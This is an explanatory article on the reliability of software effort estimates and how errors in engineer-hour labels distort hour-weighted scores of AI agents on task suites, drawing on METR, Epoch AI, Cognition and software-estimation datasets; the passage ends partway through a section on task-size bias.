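# Reliability of software effort estimates and story points as weights for AI task suites

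## How engineer hours are used to score AI agents

Software effort estimation is the practice of predicting how many hours a piece of software work will take. Companies use the estimates to set budgets and delivery dates. Some teams prefer story points, which rate the effort one work item needs relative to another and have no unit. More recently, testers have used such figures to score AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. A tester who wants long tasks to count for more than short ones needs a length for every task, often an expert's guess of the hours an engineer would need. The agent's score then depends partly on how accurate those guesses are.

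### From pass rates to hour weights

A task suite, more often called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks for testing agents. David Rein of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described the usual procedure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The agent attempts the tasks, and the testers count how many it completed. The share of tasks solved is the pass rate. Every task counts equally, so a ten-minute fix raises the pass rate as much as a week's project.

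How much this matters depends on the mix of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a coding suite of real issues from open-source Python projects, consists mostly of small jobs. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, annotators estimated that 39% of its tasks would take under 15 minutes, another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks more than four hours. Failing all three would barely lower an agent's score. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) is a suite of 20 much larger projects, including clones of whole software libraries, that are estimated to take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours each. Its main metric is still the share of attempts that pass, so a 400-hour project and a 40-hour project each make up a twentieth of the score.

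Counting finished work outside a task suite has the same problem. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives the example of a developer who writes ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in a day with AI help. If nine are minor documentation updates and one is a critical infrastructure change, the total of ten is a poor measure of the work done.

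The obvious remedy is to count each task by its hours. Give task i an hour weight hᵢ, the number of engineer hours by which it counts, and let sᵢ be 1 if the agent solves it and 0 if it does not. Then:

weighted score = Σ hᵢsᵢ / Σ hᵢ

The formula divides the hours of the solved tasks by the hours of all tasks. In a suite that gives partial credit, sᵢ can be any fraction between 0 and 1. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to the pass rate.

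Suppose a suite has two tasks, a ten-minute fix and a 40-hour project. An agent that solves only the fix and an agent that solves only the project both have a pass rate of 50%. When the tasks are weighted by hours, out of a total of 40.17, the first agent scores 0.4% and the second 99.6%. This separates the two agents, as the tester wanted, but the score now depends almost entirely on one task and its hour figure, and a reader who sees only the 99.6% cannot tell whether anyone timed the 40 hours. For this reason *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, lists time-weighted scores as an established kind of metric but holds that authors must state where the weights come from, at what level they apply and how the score is normalised.

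### Weight, scale and unit

Hour figures have three uses in scoring AI agents. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) distinguishes between using time to weight tasks and using it as an axis along which to measure AI capability. The third use is as a unit for adding up the work that agents deliver.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses hours as weights, though for office work rather than engineering. It tested five models on 100 document, spreadsheet and presentation tasks that take a person 2.32 hours on average. Its time-weighted score multiplies each task's score by its hours and sums the results, without dividing by total hours. GLM-5.2 had the highest plain average at 17.91, just ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus at 17.51. With hours as weights, Qwen3.7-Plus led with 34.73, GLM-5.2 fell to fourth with 30.13, and MiniMax M3 rose from last to third. Dividing by the suite's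 roughly 232 hours gives weighted scores of 14.9% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 13.0% for GLM-5.2. Both are lower than the plain averages because the models did worse on longer tasks. The top three plain averages are within one point of each other, so small changes can reorder them.

The time horizon uses human hours as a scale of task difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR has since updated it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which a curve fitted to its successes and failures gives it an even chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. A task's hours set its position on the curve's axis but earn it no extra credit. METR warns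 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. The method also requires that hours track difficulty, and other measures of task size may not. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that on SWE-Lancer, a suite of freelance coding jobs, a job's price had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1.

Estimated hours can also measure delivered work without a fixed task suite. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 merged pull requests from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change, and the analysts added up the hours for each contributor and day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the working days of 41 core contributors came to 24 estimated hours or more, up from 2% a year earlier. The AI company Cognition does something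 similar for paying customers. Its *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system that converts each session of the company's agent, Devin, into productive engineering hours. These totals are not divided by a suite's hours, so if the estimates are twice too high, the result is too, whereas the same error would cancel out of a weighted score. Epoch AI also treats its hours as only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

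### Whose hours

The time a task takes depends heavily on what a person already knows about the codebase and its history. Cognition's users reported that a task in unfamiliar or legacy code could require a day of ramp-up, while a developer who knew the code might finish it in minutes. A figure in hours therefore depends on both the task and the person, and the usual ways of getting such figures assume rather different people.

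Developers who estimate a task before the work starts know the project and are often the ones who will do the job. Teams record these estimates in issue trackers such as Jira, sometimes alongside the time the work took, which makes them the easiest kind to check. Anthropic used 1,000 such tickets from open-source projects. The developers knew the codebase well and had seen how long similar tickets took, so their estimates reflect the time a maintainer would need.

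Outside annotators estimate how long a task would take someone less familiar with the code. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, which produced the labels in SWE-bench Verified, asked annotators how long an experienced software engineer would need to understand the issue, arrive at a solution and write the code, after a few hours getting to know the codebase. They chose among four bins: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. The label excludes the few hours of preparation, so a newcomer might need half a day to do a single "under 15 minutes" task. Annotators also had to study the original solution before estimating the time, so they already knew one way to solve the issue.

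Some task weights come from timing people instead of estimating how long the work takes. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Because these people know little or nothing about the task beforehand, METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and expects its figures to be too high for a professional doing equivalent work in a familiar setting. Zhou and colleagues timed junior office workers without AI assistance, at least two per task, and averaged the two shortest valid times, so their figures reflect a fairly quick junior. Timing people is laborious, and some testers do it only for a sample. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a suite of professional-services tasks, experts attempted 96 tasks from scratch,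 a fifth of the total, to check the estimates. Sometimes tasks have neither a measured time nor a label. To place a 15-question mathematics contest on its scale of hours, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and divided the exam's 180 minutes accordingly.

Story points rate the effort a work item needs relative to a team's other items, rather than in hours. An item with five points should need more effort than one with three, but the ratings apply only within that team. If a suite comes from one team's work, a tester could use the points directly as weights, because only the ratios between weights affect the score. For a suite that mixes teams, the tester would need some reason to believe that a point represents the same amount of work for every team.

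Baselines time people who already have the expertise a task requires, even if they lack its context. Factoring out expertise can look odd. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP interview, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a separable differential equation take about the same time for people who can do both, although the equation seems harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. Similarly, for delivered work, Cognition's reference engineer already has the skills the task demands, and by default knows the codebase's architecture without having memorised every function. Epoch AI's reference engineer also knows the codebase, so "two hours" in the Codex analysis describes someone familiar with the code, while "two hours" in METR's time-horizon suite describes a newcomer.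 Combining the two kinds of figure in one set of weights would give too much weight to the tasks that newcomers timed.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a task took four hours. Estimates of eight hours and two hours are both off by a factor of two, but their errors are +4 and −2 in hours, or +100% and −50% in percentages. The log error, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the actual time, is the same size for both, at +0.69 and −0.69. The average log error over many tasks measures bias, the tendency to estimate too high or too low. Sigma, the standard deviation of the log errors, measures how widely they scatter around that average.

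An easier measure to interpret is the share of estimates within a factor of k of the actual time (between 1/k and k times that time). If the log errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, a sigma of 1.05 puts about half of estimates within a factor of two and about 80% within a factor of four. Cognition reports that around 50% of its estimates fall within a factor of two, which implies a sigma of about 1.03 under the same assumption.

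A rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, compares the order of the tasks by estimate with their order by actual time, and equals 1 when the orders match. The ordinary correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual times is called r_log. Anthropic found a ρ of 0.50 and an r_log of 0.67 for the developers' own estimates on the Jira tickets. The square of r_log is the share of the variation in log time that the estimates account for, here about 45%.

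r_log rises with the spread of task lengths even when the estimators are no better. If each estimate is the actual time multiplied by a random error whose logarithm has standard deviation sigma, and the logarithms of the actual times have standard deviation s, then r_log = s / √(s² + sigma²). With sigma at 1.05, r_log is 0.71 for a suite where s is also 1.05 and 0.89 for a suite where s is twice that. So estimators will look better on a suite whose tasks run from minutes to weeks than on one with a narrower range.

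Neither correlation reveals a constant bias, either. In the following invented example, estimator P triples every figure, while estimator Q overestimates some and underestimates others.

| | Actual hours | Estimator P | Estimator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Task 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Task 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Task 5 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Total | 15.5 | 46.5 | 15.5 |
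| r_log | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Within a factor of two | | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average log error | | 1.10 | 0 |
| Sigma | | 0 | 0.69 |

Which estimator is better depends on how the estimates are used. P's estimates correlate perfectly with the true hours, but they are all off by a factor of three. That factor cancels when the estimates are used as weights, so P gives the correct weighted score. For example, an agent that solves only task 4 has a true weighted score of 26%. P's hours also give 26%, while Q's give 13%. However, P's estimates can't be used to measure how many hours of work an agent delivered, while Q's total happens to be exactly right.

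Real estimators show the same pattern. Epoch AI's three model judges agree closely on the order of the pull requests, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale, but on the median pull request the highest of the three estimates is 2.5 times the lowest. The first version of Cognition's estimator was consistently too low, and multiplying every estimate by 2.08 corrected most of the error. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in its own staff's coding sessions would have taken without AI. The model's estimates had an r_log of 0.83 against 34 human labels, but most were higher than the human's.

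METR compares that 0.83 with Anthropic's 0.67, and Cognition compares its own 0.74 with Anthropic's results. These comparisons are shaky because Anthropic had tracked working time as a reference, while the human labels at METR and Cognition are estimates that people made after an agent had done the work. A high r_log for METR or Cognition shows that a model agrees with people's guesses, and those guesses could share an error.

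The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so for one hour and four hours it is two hours, while the arithmetic mean is 2.5. Rein uses the geometric mean for baselines because some people take far longer than others and would otherwise dominate the figure. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a suite of computer-use tasks, uses it for estimates. Two annotators each give a range, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the two midpoints. The geometric mean works well for a typical length but underestimates total time. Cognition gives the example of an estimator who predicts two hours and is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two. The true time is then as likely to be one hour as four, and averages 2.5. In Cognition's data, even after the correction for bias, the human estimates added up to 1.4 times the model's total. For hour weights, the choice of mean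 matters only if times vary more on some tasks than on others, because a proportional shortfall that is the same for every task cancels in the division.

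## What errors in hour estimates do to an agent's score

Multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change a weighted score, but errors that differ from task to task can change it a lot. In an invented suite, ten tasks take an engineer 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 16 and 40 hours, 79 hours in all. Agent A solves all but the two longest. Its pass rate is 80%, but the solved tasks total only 23 hours, so its weighted score is 23/79, or 29%.

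A task's true hours are the average time that the intended kind of engineer would need to complete it. Testers rarely know the true hours, so they work from labels, which are the hour figures that someone has attached to the tasks.

### Constant and uneven errors

Agent A's score would still be 29% if every label were three times too high. But a constant factor is hard to guarantee when several people write the labels, because they may mean different things by an estimate. In *The world is skewed*, slides on uncertainty in software projects, Jørgensen reports a survey of software professionals who had just estimated four systems. Asked what they had meant, 37% chose the hours they would need with few or no problems, 27% the most likely hours, 9% a figure they were unlikely to exceed, and 5% a figure they were as likely to exceed as not. The other 22% could not say or meant something else.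 If one annotator writes problem-free hours for half of a suite and another writes hours they are unlikely to exceed for the other half, the two halves have different factors and the errors no longer cancel.

The score changes only if the labels err differently on the solved tasks than on the unsolved ones. Let r be the labelled hours of a group of tasks divided by their true hours. Then:

labelled solved hours / labelled unsolved hours = (r of solved tasks / r of unsolved tasks) × (true solved hours / true unsolved hours)

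For agent A, the true ratio of solved to unsolved hours is 23 to 56, which gives a score of 29%. If the labels of the two unsolved tasks are half their true values and the other labels are correct, the ratio becomes 23 to 28 and A's score rises to 45%. If those two labels are double their true values, the score falls to 17%.

Compression, the tendency to estimate short tasks too high and long tasks too low, affects the whole suite. A simple model of it raises the true hours to a power below one. With a power of 0.7, and a constant factor that keeps four-hour tasks at four hours, a one-hour task gets a label of 1.5 hours and the 40-hour task a label of 20. The constant factor doesn't affect the score, and A scores 44%. Lower powers bring the weighted score closer to the pass rate. At a power of zero, all the labels are equal and A scores 80%. Compression therefore raises the score of an agent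 that solves mostly short tasks.

There is some evidence of compression in software estimates. *How We Predict Time Usage* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reports, from a review of studies, that estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or even too high, while projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%. This compression is much milder than the power of 0.7. If A's two unsolved tasks took 20% longer than their labels and all the other labels were correct, A would score 33%.

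### One long task

The 40-hour task makes up 51% of the suite's hours, so its label affects the score more than any other. A fourfold error in either direction on a one-hour task leaves A's score between 28% and 32%. The same error on the 40-hour task moves it to 12% if the label is 160 hours and to 47% if the label is 10 hours. METR measured a sigma of 1.05 for its own estimates, so about one in five is off by more than a factor of four.

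An error on one task can also reverse a ranking. Agent B solves the five shortest tasks and the 40-hour one, 47 hours in all. It leads A by 59% to 29% on true hours, but trails by 35% to 47% if the 40-hour task is labeled 10 hours. Both agents solve the five shortest tasks, so B leads only if the label on the 40-hour task is above 16 hours, the total for the three tasks that only A solves. With a sigma of 1.05, and the other labels correct, the label falls below 16 hours about 19% of the time.

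| Labels | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True hours | 29% | 59% |
| All labels three times too high | 29% | 59% |
| Two longest tasks labelled at half their hours | 45% | 53% |
| True hours to the power 0.7 | 44% | 54% |
| 40-hour task labelled 160 hours | 12% | 84% |
| 40-hour task labelled 10 hours | 47% | 35% |
| All labels equal (pass rate) | 80% | 60% |

If the hours are compressed to the power of 0.7, B still leads, but by 10 points instead of 30. Below a power of about 0.54, A leads.

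In practice all ten labels would contain errors. If the errors are independent and have a sigma of 1.05, A's score has a standard deviation of roughly 20 points and averages about 36% instead of 29%. The average is too high because at least one of the nine shorter tasks will usually have a label that is far too high, which reduces the share of the 40-hour task that A fails. This upward bias becomes negligible in a suite of hundreds of tasks where no single task has a large share.

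### The effective number of tasks

Unequal weights make a suite behave like a smaller one. Suppose an agent solves each task with the same probability p, independently of the others. The outcome of each task then has variance p(1 − p), and a score with weights wᵢ has variance

p(1 − p) × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

An unweighted pass rate over m tasks has variance p(1 − p)/m. The two variances are equal when

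m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

This m is the effective number of tasks, which equals the actual number when all tasks have the same weight. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) derives the same formula for weighted averages in network experiments and traces the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work. In the ten-task suite, m is 79² / 1,963, or about 3.2, and the 40-hour task accounts for 1,600 of the 1,963. Multiplying every label by the same constant leaves m unchanged, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out for survey weights.

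The 3.2 comes from the true hours, so perfect labels would not improve it. Errors in the labels usually lower the number further. To see their effect alone, suppose every task in a suite of n really takes the same time, so that the ideal weights are equal, and the labels differ only because of lognormal errors (errors whose logarithms follow a normal curve). If the logarithms have mean zero and standard deviation sigma, the average weight is exp(sigma²/2) and the average squared weight is exp(2 sigma²). For a large suite, m is therefore close to

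n × exp(sigma²) / exp(2 sigma²) = n × exp(−sigma²)

At a sigma of 1.05, a hundred tasks weighted by estimated hours give a score about as precise as 33 equally weighted tasks would. The equivalent number is 78 at a sigma of 0.5 and 11 at 1.5. For an agent that solves half of the tasks, the standard error of the score rises from 5 points with equal weights to 8.7 points at a sigma of 1.05. A tester with such a suite would do better to ignore the hour estimates and report the unweighted pass rate.

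Variation in true hours also reduces the effective number of tasks, and this reduction multiplies with the one from label errors. If true hours are lognormal with the same spread of 1.05 and the errors are independent of them, 100 tasks are equivalent to 33 with perfect labels and 11 with the actual labels.

The derivation of the formula in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook that uses it for reweighted samples, treats outcomes as unrelated to the weights. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* warns survey researchers against relying on Kish's measure where weights and outcomes are related by design. Hour weights and an agent's successes usually are related, because agents fail long tasks more often. If A is certain to fail the 40-hour task, that task adds no variation between repeated runs, and the formula makes A's score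 look noisier than it is. If A has an even chance at the task, passing rather than failing raises its score from 29% to 80%.

The effective number also does not measure bias. Compression to the power of 0.7 makes the weights more equal, which raises the effective number from 3.2 to 4.9, but it moves A's score 15 points away from its true value.

### Two kinds of random error

How random errors arise determines whether they make the labels too high or too low in total. Epidemiologists distinguish two kinds of random error, and *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* (Hoffmann, Laurier and colleagues, 2018) describes both in proportional form for the radon exposure of French uranium miners.

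Classical error means that the estimate equals the truth times random noise that is independent of the truth. An imperfect measuring device produces this kind of error, as would an annotator who guesses each task's hours separately, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

In Berkson error, the truth equals the estimate times random noise that is independent of the estimate. It arises when researchers assign one exposure figure to all miners in a job category, although each miner's real exposure differs. The time bins in SWE-bench Verified lead to a similar error if a tester gives every task in the bin from 15 minutes to an hour the same weight, because the true times vary around that weight.

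With classical error, the labels vary more than the true hours, and the largest labels tend to be too high because they often include a large upward error. Suppose true times are lognormal around a typical four hours, and true times and errors both have a spread of 1.05 on the log scale. Half of a label's distance from four hours on that scale is then error. A task labelled 40 hours typically takes about 12.6 hours, and one labelled 24 minutes typically takes about an hour and a quarter. For this reason, METR considers it likely that most of the longest tasks in its suite are overestimates.

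Classical error also makes totals too high if estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, because doubling a label adds more hours than halving it removes. The noise multiplies labels by exp(sigma²/2) on average, which is 1.74 at a sigma of 1.05. Ten tasks that truly take 79 hours in total would get labels that add up to 137 hours on average.

With Berkson error, the same factor applies to the true hours. Tasks whose labels add up to 79 hours then take an average of 137 hours in total. Hoffmann and colleagues avoid both effects by assuming noise with an average of one, but software estimates are often closer to the median time than to the mean. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) found that the ratio of actual to estimated time in a public dataset of software estimates had a median of exactly 1 but a mean of 1.81. A lognormal curve with that median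 and mean would have a sigma of about 1.09. This is only one dataset, and a curve with heavier tails fitted it better, so very large overruns are more common than the sigma implies.

An understated total affects a weighted score only if some tasks are more uncertain than others. In Bernhardsson's example, three projects have the same median of one week but sigmas of 0.5, 1 and 2, so their expected times are 1.13, 1.65 and 7.39 weeks. A tester who used the medians would weight them equally, although the third accounts for 73% of the expected work. In the ten-task suite, suppose the labels are medians and sigma is 0.5 for the eight shorter tasks and 1.05 for the two longest. The expected hours are then 26 for the tasks A solves and 97 for those it fails, so A would score 21% instead of 29%.

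Real estimates probably contain both kinds of error. Estimators who know their guesses are unreliable should move them toward the hours a typical task takes, which makes the labels vary less than the true hours, as Berkson error does. Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg, in *Software Effort Estimation by Analogy and “Regression Toward the Mean”*, give the example of a new project whose three closest past projects took an average of 5.7 work-hours per function point, a unit of software size. The average for all 81 similar projects was 17.5. If estimates based on the closest projects have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual figures, the best estimate is halfway between the two averages, at 11.6. They concluded from several sets of industrial projects that professionals' estimates include this adjustment to some extent.

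The mixture of errors makes compression hard to detect. *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012) compared studies of how overruns change with project size. Studies that measured size by actual cost found that larger projects overran by a higher percentage, while those that used estimated cost found no change or a decrease. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Projects that went badly end up among those with a high actual cost, and projects whose estimates were too high end up among those with a high estimated cost. Sorting by actual cost will therefore show compression even if the estimators have no such tendency. Jørgensen and colleagues consider controlled experiments stronger evidence. These suggest that people underestimate larger tasks more, but the tasks tested were all small.

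### Errors linked to the agent's successes

If the label errors are unrelated to both the true hours and the agent's results, they mostly add noise, which shrinks as the suite grows. For example, if an agent solves 50 of 100 equally long tasks, errors with a sigma of 1.05 scatter its weighted score around 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If it solves 500 of 1,000 such tasks, the standard deviation is about 2 points.

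Errors related to the agent's successes do not average out. If hour estimates are 20% too low on the tasks the agent solves and correct on the rest, an agent with a true score of 50% gets 44%, whether the suite has a hundred tasks or ten thousand. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* distinguishes classical error in a single exposure, which weakens its apparent association with an outcome, from error that depends on the outcome, which can bias the result in either direction.

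Label errors can be linked to the agent's success even if the annotators know nothing about the agent. Compression creates this link because agents fail more often on long tasks, whose labels are too low. Berkson error can create it too. Suppose all 100 tasks in a suite have a label of four hours, their true times vary around four hours with a sigma of 1.05, and the agent solves exactly the tasks that take less than four hours. The agent scores 50% when tasks are weighted by their labels but about 15% when they are weighted by true hours, because the tasks it fails are the longer ones and account for most of the total time.

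This is an extreme case, since an agent's success depends only loosely on human hours. The size of the bias also depends on why a task took longer than its label. If the task contained a hidden difficulty, the agent is likely to run into it too. But extra time spent because the person was tired or interrupted doesn't affect the agent, so the error is noise. Data on estimated and actual hours don't usually separate these causes.

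Suites that mix timed and estimated tasks have a similar risk. METR uses an estimate when it has no successful baseline for a task, either because nobody attempted the task or because everyone who did failed. Estimates, which are less certain, are thus more likely to belong to tasks that people found hard, and agents may well find those tasks hard too. Suppose that, in the ten-task suite, the eight tasks A solves have accurate timed hours and the two it fails have estimates with classical error at a sigma of 1.05. The two estimates would total 97 hours on average instead of 56. With that total, A would score 19%.

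Annotators who have seen the solution, as OpenAI's had for SWE-bench Verified, are another source of linked errors. If seeing it lowered every estimate by 30%, the weighted score would not change, but the effect probably varies with the kind of work. A bug that takes 16 hours to track down may need only a two-line fix, and someone who has seen the fix might label the task at four hours. Most of the work in a long but routine feature is writing the code, so seeing the finished version would lower the estimate less. If the 16-hour task in the example were such a bug, the four-hour label would raise A's score from 29% to 34%. An agent that is good at tracking down bugs would lose credit because those tasks would get too little weight.

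Errors are more likely to push the score in one direction when annotators know the agent's results. An annotator who knows that an agent finished a task in ten minutes may underestimate the hours a person would need, and one who knows that the agent failed may overestimate them. Both errors lower the agent's weighted score. Asking annotators to disregard what they know may not be enough. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that misleading or irrelevant information affects people's time estimates, that people typically do not notice or admit this effect, and that warning them beforehand helps little.

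The effect also changes comparisons between agents. Suppose annotators have seen A's results and label the eight tasks it solved at half their true hours. A's score falls from 29% to 17%. B also loses credit on the five shortest tasks, but its 40-hour task now makes up a larger share of the total, so its score rises from 59% to 64%.

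## Software estimates compared with the hours actually spent

The direct way to measure estimation errors is to record an estimate before the work starts and the time spent once it is finished. Psychologists have done this with students, survey researchers with whole software projects, and a few companies with thousands of small tasks. Some found that estimates were too low and others did not, largely because people make estimates for different purposes.

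### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were writing a final-year thesis how long they would take to finish. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, about a week less than they took.

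In further experiments in the paper, the researchers looked for the cause. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans for the task and seldom about how long earlier work had taken. Recalling earlier assignments made their predictions realistic only when the researchers also asked them to connect those experiences to the current assignment. Kahneman later called reasoning from the plan the "inside view" and reasoning from the outcomes of similar cases the "outside view".

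Not everyone accepts the inside view as the main cause. Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued in 2005 that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, consulting memory would not help much. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns in transport projects, attributes many of them to promoters who understate costs on purpose to win approval. An annotator who labels a task for someone else is not planning their own work and has no project to get approved, so neither the inside view nor strategic understatement should affect the label much. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that outsiders who predicted when another student would finish tended to expect a later date than the real one. But poor memory for durations would mislead an annotator as much as a developer.

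The students predicted dates, not hours of work. A thesis can be three weeks late without taking more hours than planned, and only the hours matter for a weight. *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (2021) reports both timing and hours for its authors' own weekly tasks. They finished 53% of the tasks in the planned week, and the tasks took a mean of 1.7 times the expected hours (median 1.4). Estimates were worst for coding and writing, where the most common ratio was 1.5 and three tasks took more than ten times the expected hours. Estimates for other kinds of task were about right. These are a few people's records of their own work, but if the pattern is general, a suite that mixes coding with other work and is weighted by estimated hours would give the coding tasks too little weight.

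### Overruns in software projects

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. Most projects (60–80%) went over their budget or schedule, and the average overrun was 30–40%. The exception was the best-known survey, the *Chaos Report* by the consultancy Standish Group, which gave an average of 89%. Moløkken (by then Moløkken-Østvold) also surveyed Norwegian companies in 2003 for a doctoral thesis, *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (2004). The table lists the surveys that measured budget overruns.

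| Survey | Projects over budget | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1984 | 61% | 34% (median) |
| United States, 1988 | | 33% |
| Netherlands, 1989 | 70% | |
| United States, 1991 | 63% | |
| Canada, 1992 | | 33% |
| United States, 1994 (Standish) | 84% | 89% |
| Norway, 2003 | 76% | 41% |

There are good reasons to doubt the 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen asked the Standish Group several times how it had chosen its sample, and it refused to answer, calling the details business secrets. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no option for a project that came in under budget. The lowest category was an overrun of less than 20%, so any underrun would have been counted as an overrun and raised the average. Standish's later reports describe a dramatic improvement in the industry, but Jørgensen, in InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*,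 thinks the first sample contained too many problem projects and the later ones were more representative.

None of the other surveys drew a random sample, and the published response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Most relied on managers' accounts of their own projects. The word "estimate" has several meanings in these surveys, as it did among the professionals Jørgensen surveyed. Moløkken-Østvold notes that it can mean a budget with a buffer for risk or a bid meant to win a contract. Researchers also calculate error differently, some dividing by the estimate and others by the actual effort, so a project estimated at 100 hours that takes 200 can be reported as off by 100% or 50%.

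A bid is the least informative of these figures because clients tend to choose low bids. Jørgensen finds that suppliers often underestimate when they compete on price, while in-house projects show no such tendency or even tend to overestimate. Clients' preference for low bids could alone explain overruns of the usual size. If five firms estimate the same job with no bias and a sigma of only 0.25, the lowest estimate will typically be about a quarter below the true cost, so a firm that wins with it will overrun by about a third.

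Testers don't pick tasks because their labels are low, so the survey average is weak evidence of how far off annotators' labels will be. The surveys are more useful as evidence that overruns differ between groups of projects. In Norway, projects for public clients overran by 67% on average and those for private clients by 21%. A suite that took its hours from budgets of both kinds would underweight public work relative to private work by a factor of 1.67/1.21, or about 1.4, and this error would not average out across tasks.

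Average overruns were about as large in later surveys as in those of the 1980s. Jørgensen notes that estimation methods have hardly changed either, since most companies still rely on expert judgement. Formal models have not replaced it because the relationship between a project's size and its effort differs from one company to the next, so a model fitted to one company's projects predicts poorly at another. Historical data and checklists help, but many companies use neither. Better methods would not remove the overruns that arise when clients choose the lowest bid.

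### Task records from companies

Tasks in a suite are usually much smaller than the projects in the surveys, and records of small tasks are rare. Derek Jones, who collects software engineering data, writes on his blog Shape of Code that until April 2026 there were only two sizeable public datasets on effort in software projects, SiP and CESAW (*Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects*, 2026).

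The SiP data come from Software in Partnership, a company that built insurance systems. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) analyses about 10,100 estimates that 22 developers made between 2004 and 2014. Cullum was a director of the company. When developers picked up a task, they estimated its hours, the client approved the figure, and the company's software then locked it. Developers logged their hours against the task, usually at the end of the day.

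These estimates had almost no overall bias. Of 8,252 tasks, 30% took longer than estimated, 33% took less time and 37% took exactly the estimated time. Shape of Code reports that about two thirds of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% were within a factor of four, which implies a sigma of about 0.7. By the formula in the previous section, 100 equally long tasks with labels this inaccurate are equivalent to about 61 tasks with perfect labels.

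CESAW, which covers 45 American projects, has a wider spread. The central 68% of its tasks took between 0.29 and 2.4 times the estimate, so sigma is about 1.05, the same as METR found for its own estimates. The way the teams made their estimates may explain part of the difference. According to *The CESAW dataset* (2021), they typically multiplied a component's size by a historical rate and then gave each activity a percentage of the result, so many task estimates were shares of a larger one.

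Practice made little difference. SiP's staff discussed their estimation errors every Friday, yet accounting for experience did not noticeably improve Jones and Cullum's models. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports the same for other datasets of short tasks. Cullum thinks the developers did learn, but that part of what they learned was to add a margin. Clients forgave tasks that finished early and complained about late ones, so the team came to add 5–20% to its estimates.

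The project mattered more in Jones and Cullum's model, where tasks with the same estimate took 0.6 times the usual hours in one project and 1.5 times in another. If a tester drew tasks from both, the same estimate would stand for 2.5 times as many hours in one project as in the other, even though the same company produced the estimates.

Better preparation may improve estimates more than practice does. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) describes 4,271 task records from Kultrix, a small Ukrainian studio whose estimates were much closer to the logged hours than SiP's. Its head, Oleksandr Padura, credits a clickable prototype that the client checks before implementation starts, which exposes misunderstandings before they can cause an overrun.

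### Whether the bias changes with task size

Compression does not cancel in a weighted score, so it matters whether developers' estimates show it. Surveys of whole projects give conflicting results. In the Dutch survey, 28% of all projects overran by 10% or more, compared with 55% of those that took more than 200 person-months. In the American survey of 1984, overruns were equally common at every project size. However, the Dutch survey sorted projects by actual effort, which can make estimates look compressed when they are not.

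SiP's tasks seem to show the opposite of compression. Jones and Cullum fitted this curve:

actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

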